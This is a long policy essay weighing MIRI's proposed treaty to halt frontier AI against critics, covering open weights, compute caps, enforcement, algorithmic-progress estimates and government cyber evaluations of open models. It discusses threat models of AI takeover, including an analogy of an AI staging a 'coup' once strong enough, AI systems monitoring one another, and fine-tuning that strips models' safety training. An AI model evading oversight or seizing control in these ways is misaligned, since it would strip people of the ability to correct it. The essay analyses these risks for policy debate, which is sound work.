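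Howard reasons that a capable AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and no one can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model away from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service. Staff at the company that built the model can still modify the full version and use it without limits, including to build better models, so their lead grows. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will need full access, and will train their own model, steal one, or seek a position at a company or agency that controls one. In 2023, Howard put the price of training a model at around $100 million, which large companies and most governments could afford. Ordinary people would be left with the narrow service. He warns that differences in power this large have historically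 led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

He would make powerful models open to everyone. Some people would misuse them, but he thinks most would use them to create things and protect one another. He also thinks many experts with full access would notice and counter threats better than a few employees of one company. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, likewise argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues more generally that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence in the future.

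Open weights also spread the power to decide how a model should behave. A company that runs a closed model sets the limits for all its users, while people who download a model can choose their own. Kapoor and colleagues add that journalists, auditors and outside researchers can examine published weights for faults the developer missed. The groups most harmed by a technology have often discovered its problems. However, weights do not show what data the developer used, how it treated its workers, or what users are doing with the model.

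Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, including centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps together with government agencies. If the system obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The treaty would prevent this and give countries time to set up proper institutions.

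MIRI's halt would address part of Howard's argument. He objects to a system in which a few companies keep building better models while everyone else has to use restricted ones. The halt would stop those companies too, so they could no longer extend their lead through ever larger training runs. Howard and MIRI agree that AI that helps build better AI tends to concentrate power, but they disagree about whether sharing it would help. Giving everyone superintelligence might prevent a dictatorship if people can control it, though it would also arm everyone who wants to do harm. MIRI believes nobody can control it, in which case sharing it would give people no power.

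But Scher and colleagues compare their treaty only with a race to superintelligence, not with a world where governments stop short of superintelligence and developers still publish their models, which many defenders of openness might prefer. Their treaty would also concentrate power in the hands of the United States and China. Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, could get lighter physical inspection, which Scher and colleagues concede might look unfair. They suggest that shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse, but they mention such safeguards only as possibilities for the new powers that governments would gain at home. Howard's worry about a handful of companies would therefore apply to two governments, and MIRI has only begun to address it.

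### What safety researchers need

Some research on AI safety is impossible without the weights. Researchers studying how a model arrives at an answer have to record the numbers inside it as it works, and sometimes change them. Testing whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning requires fine-tuning it. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow all of this. They also retire old models, after which outsiders can't repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also prevent research. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project that simulated how people behave, including their toxic speech, and needed a model that would produce it.

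Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the access that safety work requires, and the public will depend on the companies to investigate their own products. They want policymakers to consider how any AI policy would affect research. They note that this can favour either open or closed models, because open weights make models easier to study, while closed models make it easier to observe how people use them.

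The argument should matter to MIRI, because its halt is supposed to last until alignment research has a record of success. In 2024, MIRI accepted that access is valuable for research. It now replies mainly that existing models would stay usable. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running and studying open models released before a treaty, and their limits on training leave room for many experiments. For example, researchers could fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens without having to report it, and the exemption for safety evaluations could allow larger experiments.

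This is a good answer for much of today's research, but a weaker one for research that changes how developers train models, because safety and capability work overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment training, which reduces harmful and biased answers, was also instrumental in making language models commercially successful. A new method of this kind could count as restricted research under the treaty if it also made models significantly more capable. Even if officials let the work continue under review, researchers would have to wait for that decision and could not be sure of publishing the results.

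The treaty also would not give outsiders access to the strongest private models. Its officials could test models that developers trained under the new limits, but other countries would get access to those models only if the owners agreed. MIRI proposed government-funded research access to NTIA, and this would remove much of the need to publish weights for research if governments provided it on generous terms. The treaty includes no such programme, and without one, independent researchers would be limited to the open models that existed when the halt began.

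It's hard to say how much researchers could learn about alignment from open-weight models. Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, more open releases would not help much, because researchers could study the important failures only by building those dangerous systems. But this also raises doubts about MIRI's own plan, since decades of work on older models might not show whether a method would succeed with superintelligence. If stronger models instead fail in much the same ways as weaker ones, researchers would learn from each new generation, and a halt would slow them down.

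### The price of enforcement

Howard also objects that restrictions on AI can work only if governments watch everyone. Weights are just numbers, so people can copy and share them at almost no cost. Limits on training are also hard to enforce, because gamers use the same kind of chip as AI developers. Howard wrote in 2023 that gaming had more computing capacity than AI. Thousands of volunteers could install a program and train a model together over the internet, much as volunteers lent their computers to the research projects Folding@Home and SETI@Home. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who studied how chips could help governments verify limits on training, as calling such policing of private citizens highly unacceptable.

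Howard would regulate how people use AI. He argues that a model nobody runs cannot hurt anyone, so governments should hold people liable for harmful uses and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use a desktop DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would have governments secure the printers. He admits that this would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

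Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to grow even if they start small. They see export controls on chips as modest, and think testing before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. But open models follow closed ones within months, so a government that wanted to keep a capability from the public would have to restrict open weights, and then access through company servers. It would also need to approve each release. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, and warn that every later technology with dangerous uses would prompt the same demands.

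Scher and colleagues share Howard's objection to monitoring home computers, and they defend their ban on some AI research partly as a way to avoid such monitoring. They also set a limit, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask, and would leave clusters smaller than 16 H100s unmonitored. The research ban also covers methods for the kind of distributed training that Howard describes. Whether this would work in practice is a technical question, but Howard is wrong that every restriction on training has to begin with surveillance of all computers.

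However, the treaty's technical body could lower the limit, as it could the training thresholds. Governments would also have to make "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of chips, so they would still learn of some buyers far below the limit.

The treaty's monitoring would fall most heavily on researchers. A ban on research may spare millions of computer owners from surveillance, but it would subject thousands of scientists to interviews and checks on their employment. Researchers would also face punishments. Scher and colleagues say these may need to be severe, and they suggest in a footnote that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

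Both sides cite the history of encryption, which keeps messages and payments secret. The US government once restricted its export, proposed that encryption products let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan present this as a warning against restricting useful technology out of fear. Scher and colleagues list the same export rules among their precedents, as a legal framework a government could use to contain AI research.

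The precedent shows that a government can impose such rules, but also how much a society may lose if the fear turns out to be exaggerated. *All Watched Over* judges in hindsight that the loss of liberty was not worth it in two cases where the danger was real. There were Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Scher and colleagues would answer that neither spies nor terrorists threatened to kill everyone. Close supervision of a few thousand researchers is a small sacrifice if they are right about superintelligence, but if they are wrong, the mistake could last a very long time, since either the United States or China could prolong the halt.

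## Critics who accept the danger but reject the plan

Some of MIRI's sharpest critics share its fear that AI could take over the world. They research or write about AI safety and want governments to do more. But they doubt that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, or that a worldwide halt is the best way to reduce the risk. They argue mostly about the book and the limits on chips, and few discuss published weights. Several of their arguments are still relevant to estimating how much harm a release could do, and two of the rival plans would restrict open weights more than MIRI's draft treaty does.

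### How certain the danger has to be

The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on X. He thought the book's proposed ban was extremely unlikely to happen and could backfire if governments implemented it badly. He argued that if only the leading companies stopped, others would catch up, and more companies would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thought the proposal distracted from technical and political work that people could already be doing.

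Rob Bensinger of MIRI took this as a call for governments to let the race continue. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that anyone about to load their family onto a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would stop. MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 percent, and he wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many measures that each reduce the risk a little, including government monitoring of computing and ways to slow AI down once it starts speeding up its own development. He leans towards thinking that faster progress today is mildly good, partly because society would recognize the danger earlier.

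Bensinger and MacAskill therefore disagree less about the off switch than about the halt. Bensinger pointed out that the monitoring proposed in the book would preserve the option of stopping later, and MacAskill agrees that more options are better. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, takes a similar position. He rates the book's policy recommendations as poor but thinks the ability to slow AI development in future would be "extremely valuable".

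MacAskill accepts that today's alignment work may be insufficient, but he asks how anyone can be confident that nothing short of a moratorium would make a difference, even with help from advanced AI. Bensinger's reply explains why he expects current methods to fail, which doesn't quite answer that question. Scher and colleagues' argument needs less certainty, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. But they would still have to show that a combination of smaller measures couldn't reduce that risk enough.

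MIRI has a better answer to the worry about companies catching up, since a worldwide halt would stop them too. If only the American leaders paused, the strongest models in the world might soon be open ones, because some of the companies close behind, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their weights.

The two camps also disagree about how to persuade people. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* says each side thinks its own message is better public relations. Those who favour gradual measures want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language. MacAskill recalled talking to someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they considered stupid, and MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was largely responsible. This is only one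 case, but it suggests that the demand for a halt could reduce support for safety research.

### Whether the danger arrives suddenly

Clara Collier worries about AI takeover herself, but in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she argues that MIRI's policies, including the book's strict monitoring of chips, follow from a belief about how AI will develop. On this view, the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code so much that its hardware hardly matters. She says the book barely defends these assumptions. If AI improves gradually instead, researchers can learn from each generation and correct their mistakes. She adds that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's policies are impossible to carry out and would wreck the world economy.

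MIRI denies that its argument depends on a sudden jump. Bensinger notes that in the book's disaster story, AI progress stalls at around human level. He compares gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. The general eventually becomes able to stage a coup, however slowly the army grows, and tests from before that point may not show what he will do after it.

Max Harms also replied for MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the discussion of his post, Collier conceded that she had made the book's view of rapid self-improvement sound more extreme than it is. She still thinks the book's story makes sense only if the first generally intelligent AI differs radically from the systems before it.

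The comparison with the general shows that slow progress alone doesn't make testing reliable, but it leaves out the other systems that Collier expects to exist. A general finds a coup harder if other officers are watching him, and nobody knows whether AI systems would report on each other or cooperate. Collier's criticism also applies more to the book than to the treaty. Scher and colleagues derive their chip limit from the time training takes and base the research ban largely on steady improvements in algorithms, so neither rule depends on a sudden leap.

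The disagreement also affects how dangerous open weights are. If hardware is as important as Collier thinks, a downloaded model running on a few chips will stay about as capable as it was at release. But if clever code can replace hardware, people with a few chips could use any strong public model as a starting point for building something more dangerous, and MIRI's limits on chips would also be less effective.

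In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of misalignment for a general audience and the last part "pretty bad". He can see how superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, might kill everyone, but he doubts the step from there to the conclusion that everyone will die. One way to reach that conclusion is to assume that the world will change little before superintelligence arrives, but weaker AI systems may change it a great deal. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, likewise asked in its review what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

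### A slower takeoff

Weaker AI systems might help solve alignment. MacAskill imagines that people first learn to align or control a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Supporters of a "controlled takeoff" want governments to make this process slow and careful.

Raemon's *Shut It Down vs Controlled Takeoff* compares two plans that both begin with governments moving AI chips to places where they can easily monitor them. A global shutdown then stops frontier development, as MIRI's treaty would. In a controlled takeoff, frontier research continues slowly, and developers use AI systems they can control to do large amounts of alignment research. Raemon leans towards a shutdown but thinks a controlled takeoff would be much better than the present course and would make a shutdown easier to achieve.

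A commenter on the post objected that a shutdown might end after some years. Leaders lose elections or die, the balance of power shifts, and small experiments that governments can't easily ban make software more efficient. If the shutdown collapsed, the world might rush through the most dangerous period with about as much risk as before. The shutdown might also have stopped a lot of safety research. A successful controlled takeoff, by contrast, would slow down the dangerous period itself.

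Bensinger expects people and AI systems that are not yet superhuman to make "basically none" of the necessary progress on alignment if the race continues. He thinks they would need a new understanding of how intelligence works, and that an AI clever enough to provide it would probably also be clever enough to notice that its goals differ from people's. He asks those who rely on AI for alignment research what result would convince them that it wasn't working, and how much time governments would then have to respond.

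Supporters of a controlled takeoff need to answer that question, but Bensinger's own estimate is a guess about a race, not about slow development under government control. MIRI also has no full answer to the objection that a halt might collapse. Its treaty has no end date, but governments could still abandon it. If they did so after ten years, developers could start again with all the models, chips and published weights that the treaty had let people keep. The delay would have helped only if researchers had used it to make progress on alignment, or governments had used it to prepare.

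### Plan A and its ban on open weights

The nonprofit AI Futures Project worked out a controlled takeoff in detail in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander called the recommended course, Plan A, a wish list and a road map.

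Plan A would ban developers from using automated AI research to make very rapid progress. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, it would also require data centres that train frontier models to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Companies in several countries could then reach similar levels of ability. If the agreement broke down, the computing capacity built under it would be destroyed, for instance through switches that let each country disable its rival's chips.

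MIRI and the AI Futures Project treat research and weights in nearly opposite ways. MIRI's treaty would ban publishing research on better training methods, but none of its articles bans publishing weights. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would ban open weights but make companies open their algorithms. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that companies would have to provide access to their models.

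Plan A has more reason than MIRI's treaty to restrict access to new models, because it allows more progress. Under Plan A, companies keep building stronger models, so a release could give the public a dangerous ability that no earlier open model had. Under MIRI's treaty, new models would mostly have to stay below a training limit that dozens of existing models already exceed.

The AI Futures Project does not consider the ban essential. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay, one of the plan's co-authors wrote that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban. When someone objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the co-author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. This answer relies on the argument for resilience and is open to MIRI's objection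 that the defences may come too late.

The critical essay opposes the ban mainly because of privacy. With open weights, a medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers, and consumers can choose a provider that promises not to record their conversations. The essay compares this to encryption, which also protects people who seldom use it. If many ordinary people encrypt their messages, nobody looks suspicious for doing so, and anyone can start when they need to. Another participant replied that few people run models themselves, and that companies in different countries could compete to offer privacy. MIRI's treaty would protect privacy better than Plan A, because people could keep running existing open models on small clusters without telling anyone. They would lose much of this advantage if governments later had to monitor how people use models.

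Plan A also drew criticism from people closer to MIRI. One commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. But the member was open to a stricter plan if there were enough political support, and said that the report's shutdown option, Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

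Another participant pointed out that secrecy has its own weakness, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run many superintelligent systems. If researchers published the algorithm, other groups could do the same. MIRI therefore wants to prevent anyone from discovering it. If that fails, neither MIRI's treaty nor Plan A can do much to stop people with ordinary chips from using it.

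### A treaty that waits for a warning

The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, proposes a treaty that would stop AI development only if the risk became unacceptable. Countries would agree on a computing threshold above which developers would need strict oversight. Auditors would examine these developers' models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, could order a pause if it found the risk too high. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian projects, and it would need the United States and China as members.

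Its institutions resemble the off switch that Bourgon described in 2024 as MIRI's fallback. When nobody is sure of the danger, the Observatory treaty would let development continue until the institutes found the danger unacceptable, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop development until experts had good reason to think it safe.

MIRI's main argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably measure the danger. The Observatory cites nuclear power as an example of a numerical safety target. American regulators aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged. Engineers can estimate this from experience with pumps, valves and earlier reactors, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. The institutes would have to rely largely on judgement, and if they were wrong, the pause might come after a developer had lost control of an AI system. This is a serious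 problem for the conditional treaty. Cautious institutes could reduce it by ordering a pause on weak evidence, which would bring the treaty closer to MIRI's plan.

The Observatory's summary of the treaty does not mention open weights. Information security audits could make theft less likely, but a pause in development would leave downloaded copies in use. To make a pause effective, the institutes would also need the power to block a release, and would have to use it before they were certain a model was dangerous.

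The Observatory itself raises a related problem. If several groups can build superintelligence, aligned AI systems may have to defend people against unaligned ones. It notes that many alignment projects seem to assume the defence would win, but researchers have done little work to check whether it would. Published weights would increase the number of groups that the institutes and any defenders had to worry about.

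### Deciding each release separately

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, addresses open weights much more directly than MIRI's other critics do, though it is not responding to MIRI and does not call for a halt. CFG's *Beyond the binary* argues that developers should publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety.

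CFG wants safety institutes to set standards for several levels of access. Developers could continue to publish most models. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as medical researchers apply for UK Biobank data. Others could work with the model in a "sandbox" without getting the weights. CFG accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of open access, and that most of the world might then go without them.

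Each company currently decides for itself whether to release a model openly. CFG says that Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 DeepSeek updated its open model R1, which outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. CFG cautions that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. The comparison still shows that one company can withhold a model for safety reasons while another publishes a similarly capable one. A later version, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly.

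CFG's plan is close to what MIRI told NTIA in 2024, so MIRI could accept much of it. MIRI would question how reliable the tests are, and CFG partly concedes this. It cites a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. CFG hopes for better technical protection, such as training that makes models forget dangerous knowledge or resist tampering, but says these methods are still at an early stage.

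Letting approved researchers download the weights carries another risk, because any copy could leak. The sandbox is safer, though it may rule out some experiments. Neither would help if an AI system escaped from its developer before any release, which is the kind of danger MIRI most wants to prevent.

CFG's plan therefore can't replace a halt for anyone who accepts MIRI's view of the risk. But it would fill a gap in MIRI's treaty, which has no clear rule against publishing strong models that companies trained earlier and kept private. Negotiators could add CFG's access levels for those models to the treaty without changing its limits on training.

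### The complaint that the treaty is too permissive

Some people who fear extinction want to go further than MIRI's treaty. The commenter who criticised Plan A for letting researchers publish would prefer governments to dissolve AI companies and make it illegal to fund, teach or conduct AI research, and wants as little AI computing capacity in the world as possible. But the commenter agrees with MIRI about existing open weights, and would let people keep using models that are already widespread because they probably won't contribute to a loss of control.

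The treaty leaves most of the world's AI chips in declared data centres so that people can keep using today's AI. A country that abandoned the treaty could use its chips for training again. Arms-control experts call the time a country would need to build a forbidden weapon its "breakout time". At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's cap, in about 12 days. A suspected country has five days to explain itself and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has agreed, so these deadlines alone could take up half of that time. If governments had destroyed nine tenths of the chips, the same run would take almost four months.

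Scher and colleagues rely on catching violations early and punishing them. Inspectors at a declared data centre should notice quickly if its owner shuts them out, and other countries could then use force. This could work well against a smaller country, but it offers much less protection against the United States or China, which have vetoes and could retaliate. Between those two, remote switches or a much smaller stock of chips would help substantially. Scher and colleagues mention such switches only as a possible addition, whereas Plan A includes them from the start.

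Open weights make this objection stronger. A country that broke the treaty could start with the best available model instead of training one from scratch, which would shorten its breakout time. Governments could respond by reducing the number of chips available to run and retrain it.

To affect people with only a few chips, though, the treaty would have to control some hardware that consumers can buy. A contributor to the book's website wrote in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the best consumer graphics chips are probably less than ten times slower than an H100. NVIDIA also sells desktop AI chips that are often within a factor of three of an H100's speed, and the contributor expected the treaty to cover these. The draft treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to its technical body. The contributor thought a ban on the most powerful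 consumer graphics chips would be tolerable, but a ban on consumer laptops would be "very costly / impossible".

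## Whether computing limits can hold once weights are public

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit computation, but better methods keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount of it. Public weights could speed up this progress, because people can train other models on a downloaded model's answers or improve the model itself with some post-training. They can also remove its safeguards. Researchers have measured several of these effects, but never under a halt.

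### How fast training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues took their figure of threefold algorithmic progress a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues fitted equations to more than 200 test results of language models on two standard collections of text, from 2012 to 2023, to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The data cover only original training, so they exclude the post-training that produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

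Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated the rate of progress at about sixfold a year in December 2025, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Its paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates a capability score for each model and then checks the rate of progress by direct observation. One check uses models that matched an earlier capability with less computing than any model before them. The other measures how much capability rises over time among models with similar training budgets. Few models meet these conditions, which is one reason for the wide range.

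A MIRI researcher got much higher numbers the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates "catch-up" progress, the fall in the training computation needed to match what another developer has already achieved. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. The researcher fitted a line through the models that were the most efficient of their time and found that this computation fell by roughly 16- to 60-fold a year.

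A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today is a hundred times over the treaty's cap. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the cap after ln 100 ÷ ln *r* years. After twice that long, it reaches 10²² FLOP, below which nobody has to report a training run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
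| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the low end of Epoch's range, the cap would never become less effective, but at the high end it would stop preventing this capability in 14 months. Governments need years to negotiate and set up inspections, so the treaty's chances of success depend heavily on which estimate is most accurate.

The highest figures depend heavily on the starting point. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less. xAI probably used much more computing than it needed, which would inflate the 3,000-fold annual fall in training compute extrapolated from this pair. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be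 60× per Year*, a participant noted that the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold at three capability levels without the disputed models.

Even those figures may be too high. Developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks, or trained them on leaked questions. Newer models also do more computation for each answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to use.

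Other estimates are close to the treaty's assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three: the eight-month halving time, which concerns text prediction; a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. Because these rest on different kinds of evidence, they agree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that nearly all the evidence points to the computing needed falling by several times a year, and possibly by ten times or more. But according to the same piece, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

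### How much progress would continue under a halt

All these estimates come from years in which companies trained ever larger models, researchers published many of their methods, and newcomers could learn from the leaders' products. A halt would end or restrict all of this, so the estimates probably overstate how fast the cap would become less effective.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to think the difference could be large. Some improvements save a greater share of the computing as training runs get bigger. Two of these account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the paper attributes to 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They are the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The computing used to train notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year,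 so that growth may explain much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas. If future improvements also depend on scale, they would achieve less under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. However, the 88 percent is an extrapolation, and developers would keep the improvements they already have.

Newer data suggest that models can still improve a lot without larger training runs. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 142.2, while its V3.2 model of December 2025 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ and scored 146.5. V3.2 used a fifth of the training compute of the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and scored 20 points higher. The uncertainty ranges of the two DeepSeek models overlap, but the difference from GPT-4 is too large to be noise. But other companies were training much larger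 models during those years, and their results may have helped DeepSeek.

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Many people believe that Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distilling American models, although several of those developers deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning and strengthen their defences against distillation, while the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The article forecasts that, if these measures work, the lag of Chinese models will grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. Even if the lag does grow, it would be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

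Epoch AI also suggests that most progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. A strong model can write or select such data, so a halt would cut off one source of progress by preventing stronger models from appearing, but existing models would remain in use. A company can stop customers from distilling a model on its own servers, or at least make it harder, but nobody can do this for a model with public weights. Any model released this way before a halt could therefore be used to train new models indefinitely.

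A strong public model can help developers build a model of similar ability with less computing, but it isn't clear that it can help them go far beyond that ability. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 times the computing that the treaty would allow for a new model. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, developers could train an equivalent within the cap after 1.6 years. If it fell 60-fold a year, they could do so after five months. Either way, this would hardly matter, since anyone can already download K2.5. A model much better than the best existing ones would threaten the treaty, but these estimates are little help in predicting how soon developers could build one. MIRI's 60-fold figure is therefore a weaker argument against computing limits than it first appears.

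The treaty would let companies keep offering the stronger models on their servers, so developers could continue to distil them unless the companies prevented it. Public models could then catch up with the best private ones without anybody leaking or publishing the private models' weights.

### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Epoch AI does this with its index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days from a closed model's public release to the publication of an open model's weights.

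Two government bodies have tested open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some within a data analyst's ability and others requiring an expert. It also had each model attack a simulated company network ten times. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in several subjects. Barry later ranked GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's separate index of cyber abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

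| Who measured | Open model | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models up to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models from January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
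| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General ability | 175 days |

These lags are much shorter than the 21 months MIRI found in 2024 between GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, but they don't show a clear trend. The cyber gap had narrowed by AISI's tests, which measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch's general lag grew slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had risen to 93 days by 3 December, only because no better open model had appeared. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score with a private model well before they release anything, so the lag behind their best work is longer.

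*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests whose questions developers cannot have seen. It also explains why private tests may overstate the gap. The people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly.

A lag in months also hides how uneven progress is. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon repeat those jumps. Three months later, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, which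 involved exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models achieved full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation. Closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers may learn little about attacks.

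Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that a downloadable model can carry out a long task by itself, and that kind of ability would make it hard to justify leaving inference unmonitored. It does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The computation needed to run capable open models is also falling. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. One reason is that developers now train open models on about 20 times more data per weight than the optimum estimated in a well-known 2022 study. Training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. With training computation fixed, 20 times more data per weight therefore means a model with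 √20, or about 4.5, times fewer weights, which takes about 4.5 times less computation to run. A cap on training would not discourage this and might even encourage it, since developers who could not train larger models would have more reason to make small ones efficient.

### What further training can add

The treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on retraining older models is safe only if that much post-training adds little capability, and there is little public evidence on whether it does. Developers of open reasoning models rarely publish how much computation they used for post-training. DeepSeek-R1's post-training may have used several times the cap, but that figure is only a rough inference.

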